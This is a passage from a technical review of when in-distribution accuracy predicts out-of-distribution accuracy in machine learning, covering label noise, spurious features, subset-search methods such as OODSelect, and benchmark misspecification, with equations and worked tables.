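ID accuracy can be a useful guide to OOD accuracy early in training but misleading later. On Camelyon17, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then fell as ID accuracy kept rising, so a developer who always picks the model with the highest ID accuracy would miss the one with the highest OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues recommend tracking several measures, such as accuracy on more than one distribution.

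Selecting models by ID accuracy can also keep researchers from noticing that higher ID accuracy sometimes goes with lower OOD accuracy. Teney's team gives the example of Spawrious, a benchmark for spurious correlations. Its developers tuned every method for ID accuracy, which came out at 98% to 99% for all of them, and reported no correlation with OOD accuracy. Their plot would have been missing any model with somewhat lower ID accuracy but better OOD accuracy.

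Smaller trade-offs take more labeled OOD examples to detect. In the cow example, a few hundred photographs would be enough to show that a model relies on the background. Detecting differences like those between the standard Camelyon17 classifiers requires more precision, and measuring one model's accuracy to within a percentage point takes about 6,000 independent examples if that accuracy is near 80%. Comparing two models on the same examples usually takes fewer, but the gain from choosing the better one may still be too small to justify the labeling.

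Teney's team suggests that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. Mild shifts give a rising line, larger ones a vertical line or no clear trend, still larger ones a falling line, and the most severe ones a flat line with low OOD accuracy. The team calls this ordering informal, and a developer can't use it to predict the pattern for a new task. Knowing the size of the shift isn't enough, because the same shift can give either slope, as in the cow example.

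### How label noise can reverse the trend

Wrong labels are another possible cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies models that fit every label in a noisy training set. If a photograph of a cow is labeled "camel", a model can't use the animal's shape to reproduce that label, so it has to memorize the label using other details, such as the pattern of leaves in one corner. The paper calls details unrelated to the class "nuisance features". Relying on them may reduce ID accuracy only slightly, but a shift in them can change many predictions at once.

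Their theorem applies this idea to a linear classifier, which predicts the positive class when its weighted sum of the features is above zero. The shift changes only the nuisance features, by independent random amounts. Suppose the classifier gives nonzero weights to $m$ nuisance features. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The size of each of these weights is between $\tau$ and $M$.
2. The shift tends to push against the weights. Averaged over the $m$ features in proportion to the size of their weights, the push is at least $\gamma$.
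3. No positive score is above $\tau\gamma m$. The shift lowers scores by at least this much on average, so it is enough to turn a typical positive prediction negative.

The probability that the shift turns a given positive prediction negative is then at least

$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{m\left(\tau\gamma - C/m\right)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2},$$

where $C$ is the highest positive score and $\sigma$ measures the random variation of the shift in each feature.

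For example, let $\tau = 0.1$, $M = 0.2$, $\gamma = 0.25$, $\sigma = 0.3$ and $C = 1.5$. With 60 nuisance features, the lower bound is zero. It rises to 75% with 100 features and to more than 99.9% with 200. The shift affects the features independently, so its random effects tend to cancel out as the number of features grows, while its consistent harm to the classifier adds up.

A shift that lowers every score can't turn a negative prediction positive. If the classes are equally common, accuracy is still 50% when every prediction becomes negative. Sanyal and colleagues extend the result to mixtures of shifts that push in opposite directions and to data where only some scores are small.

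They also connect the first condition to label noise. They prove that one type of linear model that fits every noisy label exactly is likely to have at least one large nuisance weight. This only partly supports the condition, which requires all $m$ weights to be at least $\tau$.

#### A shift that pushes against the model

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Sanyal's team simulated data with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, and flipped 20% of the training labels. They built separate OOD data for each trained classifier by moving the nuisance features against that classifier's weights. This resembles an attack more than a natural shift, where all models are tested on the same new data.

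They then varied the angle between the shift and the direction that would hurt the classifier most. With noisy labels, the correlation was negative when the angle was below 45° and became more positive as the angle approached 90°. As in Miller and colleagues' Gaussian theory, a random shift in this many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given classifier, so the angle would rarely be below 45°.

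#### Experiments on images

A spurious feature that many models share could provide this alignment, and the experiments on images combine label noise with a spurious correlation.

In the first, small neural networks learned to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The digits' colors were correlated with the labels, but less strongly in the OOD data. Sanyal and colleagues varied the networks' width from 16 to 2,048 units and trained each network until it fit every training label. ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated when there was little label noise and negatively correlated when there was more.

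The second experiment used about 400 pretrained networks, fine-tuned on FMoW satellite images of five types of building or land use. For 90% of the training images, the type matched one that the team had assigned to the image's region of the world. The team added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and used images from later years as OOD data.

| Training labels and models | Correlation between ID and OOD accuracy |
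|---|---|
| Clean labels, all fitted | Positive |
| Noisy labels, not all fitted | Positive but weaker |
| Noisy labels, all fitted | Negative |
| Noisy labels, region unrelated to the type | Almost zero |

Noise, memorization and the spurious correlation were all needed to produce the negative correlation here. The models that didn't fit every label were stopped early, more strongly regularized or narrower, so ordinary precautions against overfitting may prevent the reversal. The experiment shows that label noise can reverse the trend in real images, but its noise level of 0.5 is very high, and it doesn't show that the amount in a typical dataset would have the same effect.

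#### How this fits with clean labels

The spurious correlation in FMoW didn't produce an inverse trend when the labels were clean, but Teney's team found inverse trends without adding label noise. *Understanding Domain Generalization* suggests a way to reconcile these results. It treats cases where the input lacks some of the information needed to determine the label as a form of label noise.

In the cow example, shape gives the wrong answer for 20% of photographs. For a model that uses only shape, these are equivalent to mislabeled animals, and a model that also uses the background gets more of them right on ID data. In Teney's linear model, $\varepsilon_{\text{inv}}$ has the same effect. Without it, the invariant features would predict the target perfectly, and standard training would gain nothing from using a spurious one. This connection is plausible, though neither set of experiments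 tested it on the other's data.

### Why more data may not help

More training data usually improves both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, as it did on CIFAR-10. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulation, this was true only with clean labels. With 20% label noise, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy.

As the training set grows, the share of wrong labels stays the same but their number rises, from about 60 in a set of 300 examples to about 120 in a set of 600. The classifiers trained on larger noisy sets learned the useful feature better, which raised ID accuracy. They also used more nuisance features and gave them larger weights, which made the classifiers more vulnerable to a shift aimed at their weights.

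In the same simulation, stronger regularization raised both in-distribution and OOD accuracy, but larger noisy training sets still led to lower OOD accuracy at every regularization strength. The negative trend between the two accuracies therefore came from varying the amount of noisy data, and varying only the regularization would have produced a positive trend.

Teney and colleagues give a simpler reason to doubt that more data would help. If 95% of the cows in a dataset stand on grass, collecting ten times as many photographs in the same way doesn't change that percentage. More varied data could, which fits Fang and colleagues' results for CLIP.

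### Related results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work partly supports these findings but doesn't directly replicate either study. The correlation still seems to be positive on common ImageNet shifts. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compared models trained on unlabeled images. Their ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNetV2 and at about 0.6 with accuracy on artwork, sketches and images chosen to be difficult. The larger shifts weakened the correlation but didn't reverse it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) argues that a positive overall correlation can hide subsets of the test data where accuracy on the line doesn't hold.

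*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a trade-off in two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. As their fine-tuning data included more images with spurious correlations, both models became more accurate on new kinds of spurious correlation and less accurate on images without one. This suggests that training a model to handle misleading cues can reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. Because the fine-tuning data varied, it isn't an inverse correlation among models trained on one dataset.

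*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed one model through training. Its ID performance gradually improved, but its OOD performance didn't change in the same way. The checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy also had one of the worst OOD perplexities, a measure of how little probability a model gives to the correct answers. Some later checkpoints were more confident and could still be accurate, but their confident mistakes made perplexity much worse. A developer who wants the most accurate checkpoint could therefore pick the wrong one by comparing perplexity, even with labeled OOD data.

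## Subsets hidden in the average, and what benchmarks test

Models with higher ID accuracy can do better on an OOD test set as a whole but worse on part of it. OOD accuracy is an average over examples, so a large gain on some of them can outweigh a loss on the rest. In the invented example below, part A holds 60% of the test images and part B holds the other 40%.

| Model | ID | OOD, part A | OOD, part B | OOD, all images |
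|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 80% | 55% | 70% | 61% |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 90% | 66% |

From each model to the next, ID accuracy rises by 10 points and overall OOD accuracy rises by 5, even though accuracy falls on most of the OOD images. The overall trend also depends on the share of images in each part. At a site where part A made up more than 80% of the images, overall accuracy would fall across the same three models.

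Liang and colleagues found a falling trend of this kind in a minority group, but they knew in advance which images belonged to it. Most test sets don't include this information, so researchers have to find the subsets from the models' results on individual examples.

### Following single images across models

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, made a separate plot for each image. They tested networks at many stages of training, which gave them models with a wide range of accuracies. The profile of an image $z$ is the function

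$$A_z(p) = \Pr\left[\text{a model with ID accuracy } p \text{ classifies } z \text{ correctly}\right].$$

Averaging the profiles of all the images in an OOD test set gives OOD accuracy as a function of ID accuracy, which is the trend in the usual plot. On ImageNetV2, the trend stays tight even when averaging only the dog pictures. The profiles of single images vary much more, and Kaplun's team sorted them into four types.

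| Type | Profile |
|---|---|
| Easy | Even weak models are usually right |
| Hard | Even the best models are usually wrong |
| Compatible | The chance of a correct answer is close to the model's overall accuracy |
| Non-monotone | The chance of a correct answer falls over some range, by more than 0.1 in total |

One non-monotone image shows a Dalmatian with a soccer ball. Only the more accurate models detect the ball, which shifts their predictions away from the label "Dalmatian". Ambiguous or wrong labels like this one explain some, but not all, of the falling profiles. The team found all four types in both ID and OOD data.

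These images are also evidence against one explanation of the line. Recht and colleagues described a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill. Kaplun's team proves that, in this model, a more accurate classifier is at least as likely as a less accurate one to be right on every image. The model can therefore describe the average well and still be wrong about individual images.

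#### CIFAR-10-Neg

Kaplun and colleagues used CINIC-10, which had a tight rising line in the 2021 survey, to build a test set with the opposite trend:

1. They kept only the CINIC-10 test images that a CLIP model, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, classified correctly. This was meant to remove ambiguous and mislabeled images.
2. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how much each remaining image's profile fell.
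3. They took the 100 images with the largest falls in each of the ten classes.

On the resulting 1,000 images, called CIFAR-10-Neg, accuracy drops by about 20 points as CIFAR-10 accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The same happened with DenseNet-121, an architecture the team hadn't used to choose the images, so the drop isn't specific to the ResNets. But a fully trained network scores far above 80% on CIFAR-10, so the drop occurs among models that a developer would seldom use.

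When networks of the same two designs were first trained on ImageNet, the trend reversed, and they did better on CIFAR-10-Neg as their CIFAR-10 accuracy rose. CLIP models also improved, but this is weaker evidence because the filter in the first step guarantees that the fully fine-tuned CLIP model scores 100%. Pretraining also removed nearly all the non-monotone profiles from the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. The images on which better models did worse without pretraining can therefore be classified correctly, and whether a model gets worse on them depends on what it learned beforehand.

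### A search for large falling subsets

CIFAR-10-Neg consists of the most extreme images, so it doesn't show how much of a normal test set can have a falling trend. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with OODSelect, a method that searches an OOD test set for a subset of a chosen size on which ID and OOD accuracy are as negatively correlated as possible.

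Let $Z_{ij}$ be 1 if model $i$ classifies example $j$ correctly and 0 otherwise, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the subset includes example $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy of model $i$ on the subset is then

$$\text{acc}^{s}_i = \frac{\sum_j Z_{ij}\,s_j}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect therefore lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1 and adjusts these values by gradient descent to minimize

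$$\text{corr}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{ID}),\; \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}^{s})\right) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the correlation across models on the probit scale. The second is a penalty that keeps the subset close to the chosen size $S$.

A search like this could succeed by exploiting chance mistakes of particular models. To guard against that, the team randomly assigned 60% of the models to choosing the subset, 20% to choosing the best settings for the search, and the last 20% to calculating the reported correlations. The team used between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset, from AlexNet to vision transformers for images and from BERT to GPT-2 for text.

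For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below, the team's threshold for a falling trend. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less. The last column gives the ordinary correlation for a set of the same size, made up of the examples that models most often got wrong.

| OOD data | Correlation, all examples | Largest falling subset | Correlation | Rank correlation | Hardest examples |
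|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new institution | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments: online comments, other demographic groups | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS: photographs from another collection | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
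| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Terra Incognita: animals at a new camera site | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS: sketches of objects | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

For the X-rays, a plot in the paper shows a correlation of 0.86 for the full set and −0.60 for the subset of 55,000 images. The −0.60 differs from the −0.46 in the table by about one standard error. The negative correlation is much stronger on smaller subsets, at −0.99 for 30,000 images and −0.83 for 50,000.

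The result varies widely between datasets. On PACS the method found almost nothing, and even the 6% is doubtful because the rank correlation is positive. The two measures also have opposite signs for hospital 5 of Camelyon17. The team writes that using rank correlation does not change its conclusions, which is true for the X-rays and the comments but not for PACS or Camelyon17.

On the full test sets, the correlation is 0.95 for VLCS and 0.80 for hospital 5, but the rank correlations are only 0.61 and 0.48. Very weak models probably produce much of the linear trend in these cases, so the linear relationship that the subsets break was already weaker among good models than the first column suggests.

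The conference version's abstract states that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of mixing different kinds of examples, where the preprint had "is often". The weaker wording fits better because the results differ so much across the seven OOD test sets.

#### How large is the affected group?

MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a public account of the study, reports that some of the best X-ray models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. As another invented example shows, a subset can have a falling trend even if most of its examples don't. The result therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of patients would be better off with a weaker model.

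| Images | Share of the test set | Change in accuracy per extra point of ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 20% | −1.0 |
| Group 2 | 50% | +0.3 |
| Group 3 | 30% | +2.0 |
| Groups 1 and 2 together | 70% | −0.07 |
| All images | 100% | +0.55 |

Here the search could report a subset with 70% of the images on which accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, although better models do worse on only 20% of the images. Accuracy on the 70% subset falls by only 0.07 points for each point of ID accuracy gained. The correlation could still be close to −1, because it measures how closely the models follow a line, not how steep the line is. In the X-ray data, the correlation rises steadily from −0.99 at 30,000 images to about zero at 60,000, as expected if the larger subsets mix other images with a core on which accuracy falls strongly.

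This also explains how stronger models can do worse on large subsets even though, as Mania and Sra found, weaker models are seldom right where stronger ones are wrong. Suppose a weaker model is right and a stronger one wrong on 5% of a test set. If all those examples lie in a subset covering half the test set, the stronger model can score up to 10 points lower on that subset, and a 10-point drop is more than enough to produce a strong negative correlation.

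### What the controls rule out

OODSelect looks for a negative correlation, so finding one isn't surprising. The most important safeguard is testing on models that played no part in the selection. The trend would have vanished for those models if the method had only exploited chance errors. A random split can still put related models, such as a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152, in different groups, so the team also tried assigning each model family entirely to one group. This changed the strength of the negative correlation but not the team's conclusions.

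Random subsets of the same size had correlations within 0.02 of those for the full test sets, so the reversal doesn't come from using fewer examples. But this result is unsurprising, because a random sample should behave like the whole set.

The control with the hardest examples is meant to rule out the possibility that the method simply collects difficult images or wrong labels. It can't do this for small subsets. If almost every model gets every image wrong, all their scores are close to zero and there is no trend to measure, and the paper's table lists many correlations of exactly 0.00. For somewhat larger sets, the control's correlation is sometimes clearly negative, at −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays and −0.51 for the 500 hardest images from hospital 5. Difficulty therefore seems to account for part of the effect, but it can't account for all of it, since OODSelect reaches −0.98 with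 7,500 X-rays.

Wrong labels remain a possible cause, because mislabeled examples don't have to be among the hardest. In a two-class task, a model that recognizes the true class 70% of the time will match a wrong label 30% of the time, and a model that recognizes it 90% of the time will match a wrong label only 10% of the time. Measured accuracy on mislabeled images therefore falls as models improve, even without any spurious feature, and this applies to test models as much as to the models used in the selection. Kaplun's team made the same point and filtered its images with CLIP for that reason, but OODSelect has no such filter. Differences in labeling rules would have a similar effect, and the X-ray collections used for training already differ in how people annotated them.

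Vision-language models, which classified the images without training on the ID data, provide some evidence against this explanation. Their accuracy on the selected subsets rose with their ID accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17. If wrong labels dominated the subsets, the better of these models should have done worse on them too. But models that have learned little about medical images may differ mainly in how often they give each answer. If the same answer is more common in both test sets, models that give it more often could score higher on both for that reason alone.

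The team also split only the models, testing new ones on the same selected examples. OODSelect provides no rule for deciding whether a new patient's X-ray belongs to the falling subset.

### Does anything tie the subsets to spurious features?

A falling trend shows that models with higher ID accuracy learned something that hurts their accuracy on these examples. Before calling it a spurious feature in the usual sense, researchers would want to identify it, or at least show that changing it changes the predictions.

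The X-rays are the best case because they come with clinical and demographic records. The paper reports that "Pleural Other", a category of conditions of the lung's lining, appears in 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. The share of X-rays without any finding is nearly the same (39% and 38%), so the method didn't just pick one class that better models predict less often. Sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differ significantly between the subset and the full set, though with tens of thousands of images even a small difference can be statistically significant. A model might, for example, treat a visible tube as a sign of disease, but the team didn't test this.

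For Terra Incognita, the paper contrasts selected images of partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots with excluded images of bobcats centered in daylight. This contrast is consistent with a model that relies on daylight, but equally consistent with the selected images being harder.

The team also asked language and vision-language models to describe what sets the subsets apart. Some answers did not fit the images. The models gave "extreme weather conditions" for PACS, where the OOD images are sketches, and "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, which contains photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people. The team calls this approach inconsistent.

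Another check compared subsets of different sizes that the method had chosen independently. They overlapped more than random subsets would, so the method repeatedly selects the same examples. However, it would also repeatedly select mislabeled images.

A baseline that selected the OOD images least similar to the ID images, according to CLIP, did not find the negative correlations, so the subsets aren't just the most unusual images. Overall, there is good evidence that some test sets contain consistent groups on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. Spurious features are a plausible cause for the X-rays, but this explanation is mostly untested elsewhere. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues partly avoid the problem by defining as spurious any correlation that raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy. Under that definition, a subset on which accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises is nearly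 proof of a spurious correlation, but calling the correlation spurious no longer explains why accuracy falls.

### When a shift penalizes a spurious feature

OODSelect searches for failures inside existing benchmarks. In related work, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) ask in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* whether the benchmarks as a whole can detect reliance on spurious features. Standard training (ERM) often has the highest OOD accuracy, ahead of methods designed to ignore spurious features, and models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too. Both observations seem odd if spurious features are harmful. The researchers attribute them to misspecified benchmarks, which are meant to test for reliance on these features but whose shifts don't penalize it.

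The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. Its predecessor, the 2024 workshop paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition in words: the correlation between the non-causal feature and the label must reverse in the OOD data, or the feature must become sufficiently noisy relative to its signal.

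A small calculation shows what "sufficiently" can mean. Suppose the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a model has two features with independent noise of variance 1. The invariant feature has mean $y$ on both distributions. The spurious feature has mean $y$ on ID data and $ky$ on OOD data, so $k$ is the share of its strength that survives the shift. The two features are equally useful on ID data, so standard training gives them equal weight and classifies by their sum, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The accuracies are

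$$\text{acc}_{ID} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 92.1\%, \qquad \text{acc}_{OOD} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1+k}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

A model that uses only the invariant feature has an accuracy of $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, on both distributions. A model that also relies on the other feature does worse than this under the shift only if $(1+k)/\sqrt{2} < 1$, that is, if $k < \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$.

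| Strength left after the shift, $k$ | OOD accuracy using both features | OOD accuracy using the invariant feature | More accurate OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 84.1% | Both features |
| 0.7 | 88.5% | 84.1% | Both features |
| 0.41 | 84.1% | 84.1% | Equal |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% | Invariant feature |
| −1 | 50.0% | 84.1% | Invariant feature |

In the second row, the spurious feature has lost almost a third of its strength. The model that uses it loses 3.6 points and the other model loses none, but the model that uses it still has the higher OOD accuracy. A benchmark with this shift would rank the less robust model first, and a method that successfully removed the spurious feature would appear to do harm. This could explain why studies have repeatedly found that no method designed to ignore spurious features consistently beats standard training on WILDS and DomainBed, a similar collection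 of OOD benchmarks.

Extra noise in a feature can also make relying on it lower OOD accuracy, as in Teney and colleagues' linear model. If the feature here keeps its full strength, relying on it lowers accuracy only when its OOD noise variance exceeds 3.

### The audit, and what a line can prove

When the conditions hold, according to Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, accuracy on the line disappears, so they test datasets by checking whether it is present. An audit of leading OOD datasets found that a few pass but most still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that those datasets are misspecified for studying spurious features. To find more datasets that pass, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can abruptly change which patients come to a hospital and why. A cue that used to accompany one diagnosis may then stop doing so.

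The line is an imperfect test of a benchmark because the theory compares classifiers that differ in how much they use the spurious feature, while a testbed contains only the models that someone happened to train. In the earlier example with cows and camels, the trend rose despite reversed backgrounds when all the models relied on the background equally. A line can therefore mean that the shift is harmless or that the models all rely on the spurious feature to the same degree. A loose or absent line doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, either. Repetitive test images, for example, can scatter the points even if using spurious features doesn't lower accuracy on the benchmark.

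A benchmark is misspecified only for a particular purpose. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguished two kinds of shift that benchmarks tended to mix. In a diversity shift, the test data come from a visibly different domain, as when a model trained on photographs has to classify sketches. In a correlation shift, the relation between a feature and the label changes. The standard example is Colored MNIST, where digits are red or green and the link between color and label flips in the test data. Most research had focused on datasets dominated by diversity shift. Such a dataset can reasonably test whether a model copes with a new domain such as sketches, and a linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy doesn't make it unsuitable for that use.

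### Are harmful spurious features rare?

Some researchers take the line as evidence that spurious features seldom do harm in practice. On this view, benchmarks built from real data show a rising line because real-world shifts rarely weaken these features enough to matter. A dataset built to break the line would then measure robustness to shifts that models rarely encounter.

*Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023), by Sreekumar and Boddeti, supports this position by reserving the term "spurious" for correlations that fail under natural distribution shifts. It gives a green stop sign as an example of an unnatural shift. A model that recognizes stop signs partly by their red color would make a mistake on a green sign, but it would do well on any road with ordinary signs. By this definition, a feature that stays predictive across all natural shifts isn't spurious, and there is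 no reason to make a model ignore it. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that researchers disagree about how widely a correlation has to hold. Some require it to hold only on the test set, while others require it to hold in quite different settings.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues accept that a correlation can hold on average but argue that the average is too narrow a view. For example, occupation and gender are correlated in both training data and real-world test data because of historical bias. A recommendation system that relies on this correlation may keep a high average accuracy in every new dataset and still work badly for people who don't fit the pattern. This argument is strong where errors on a particular group matter, as in medicine, but it doesn't show that the average is misleading for a developer who cares only about the total number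 of errors.

The benchmarks can't show how often reversals happen, which is the other part of the dispute. Researchers built many of them from whatever labeled data they could get, and others, such as Waterbirds, because they expected a failure, so the benchmarks aren't a random sample of the shifts that deployed models encounter. The tight lines on FMoW and ImageNetV2 show that some natural shifts leave the useful features largely intact, while the trade-off that Teney and colleagues found in classifying paper abstracts from another time period shows that others don't. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes Salaudeen's worry that the field has come to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. A better estimate of how often that assumption fails would need a collection of shifts from real deployments, chosen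 before anyone had seen how models performed on them.
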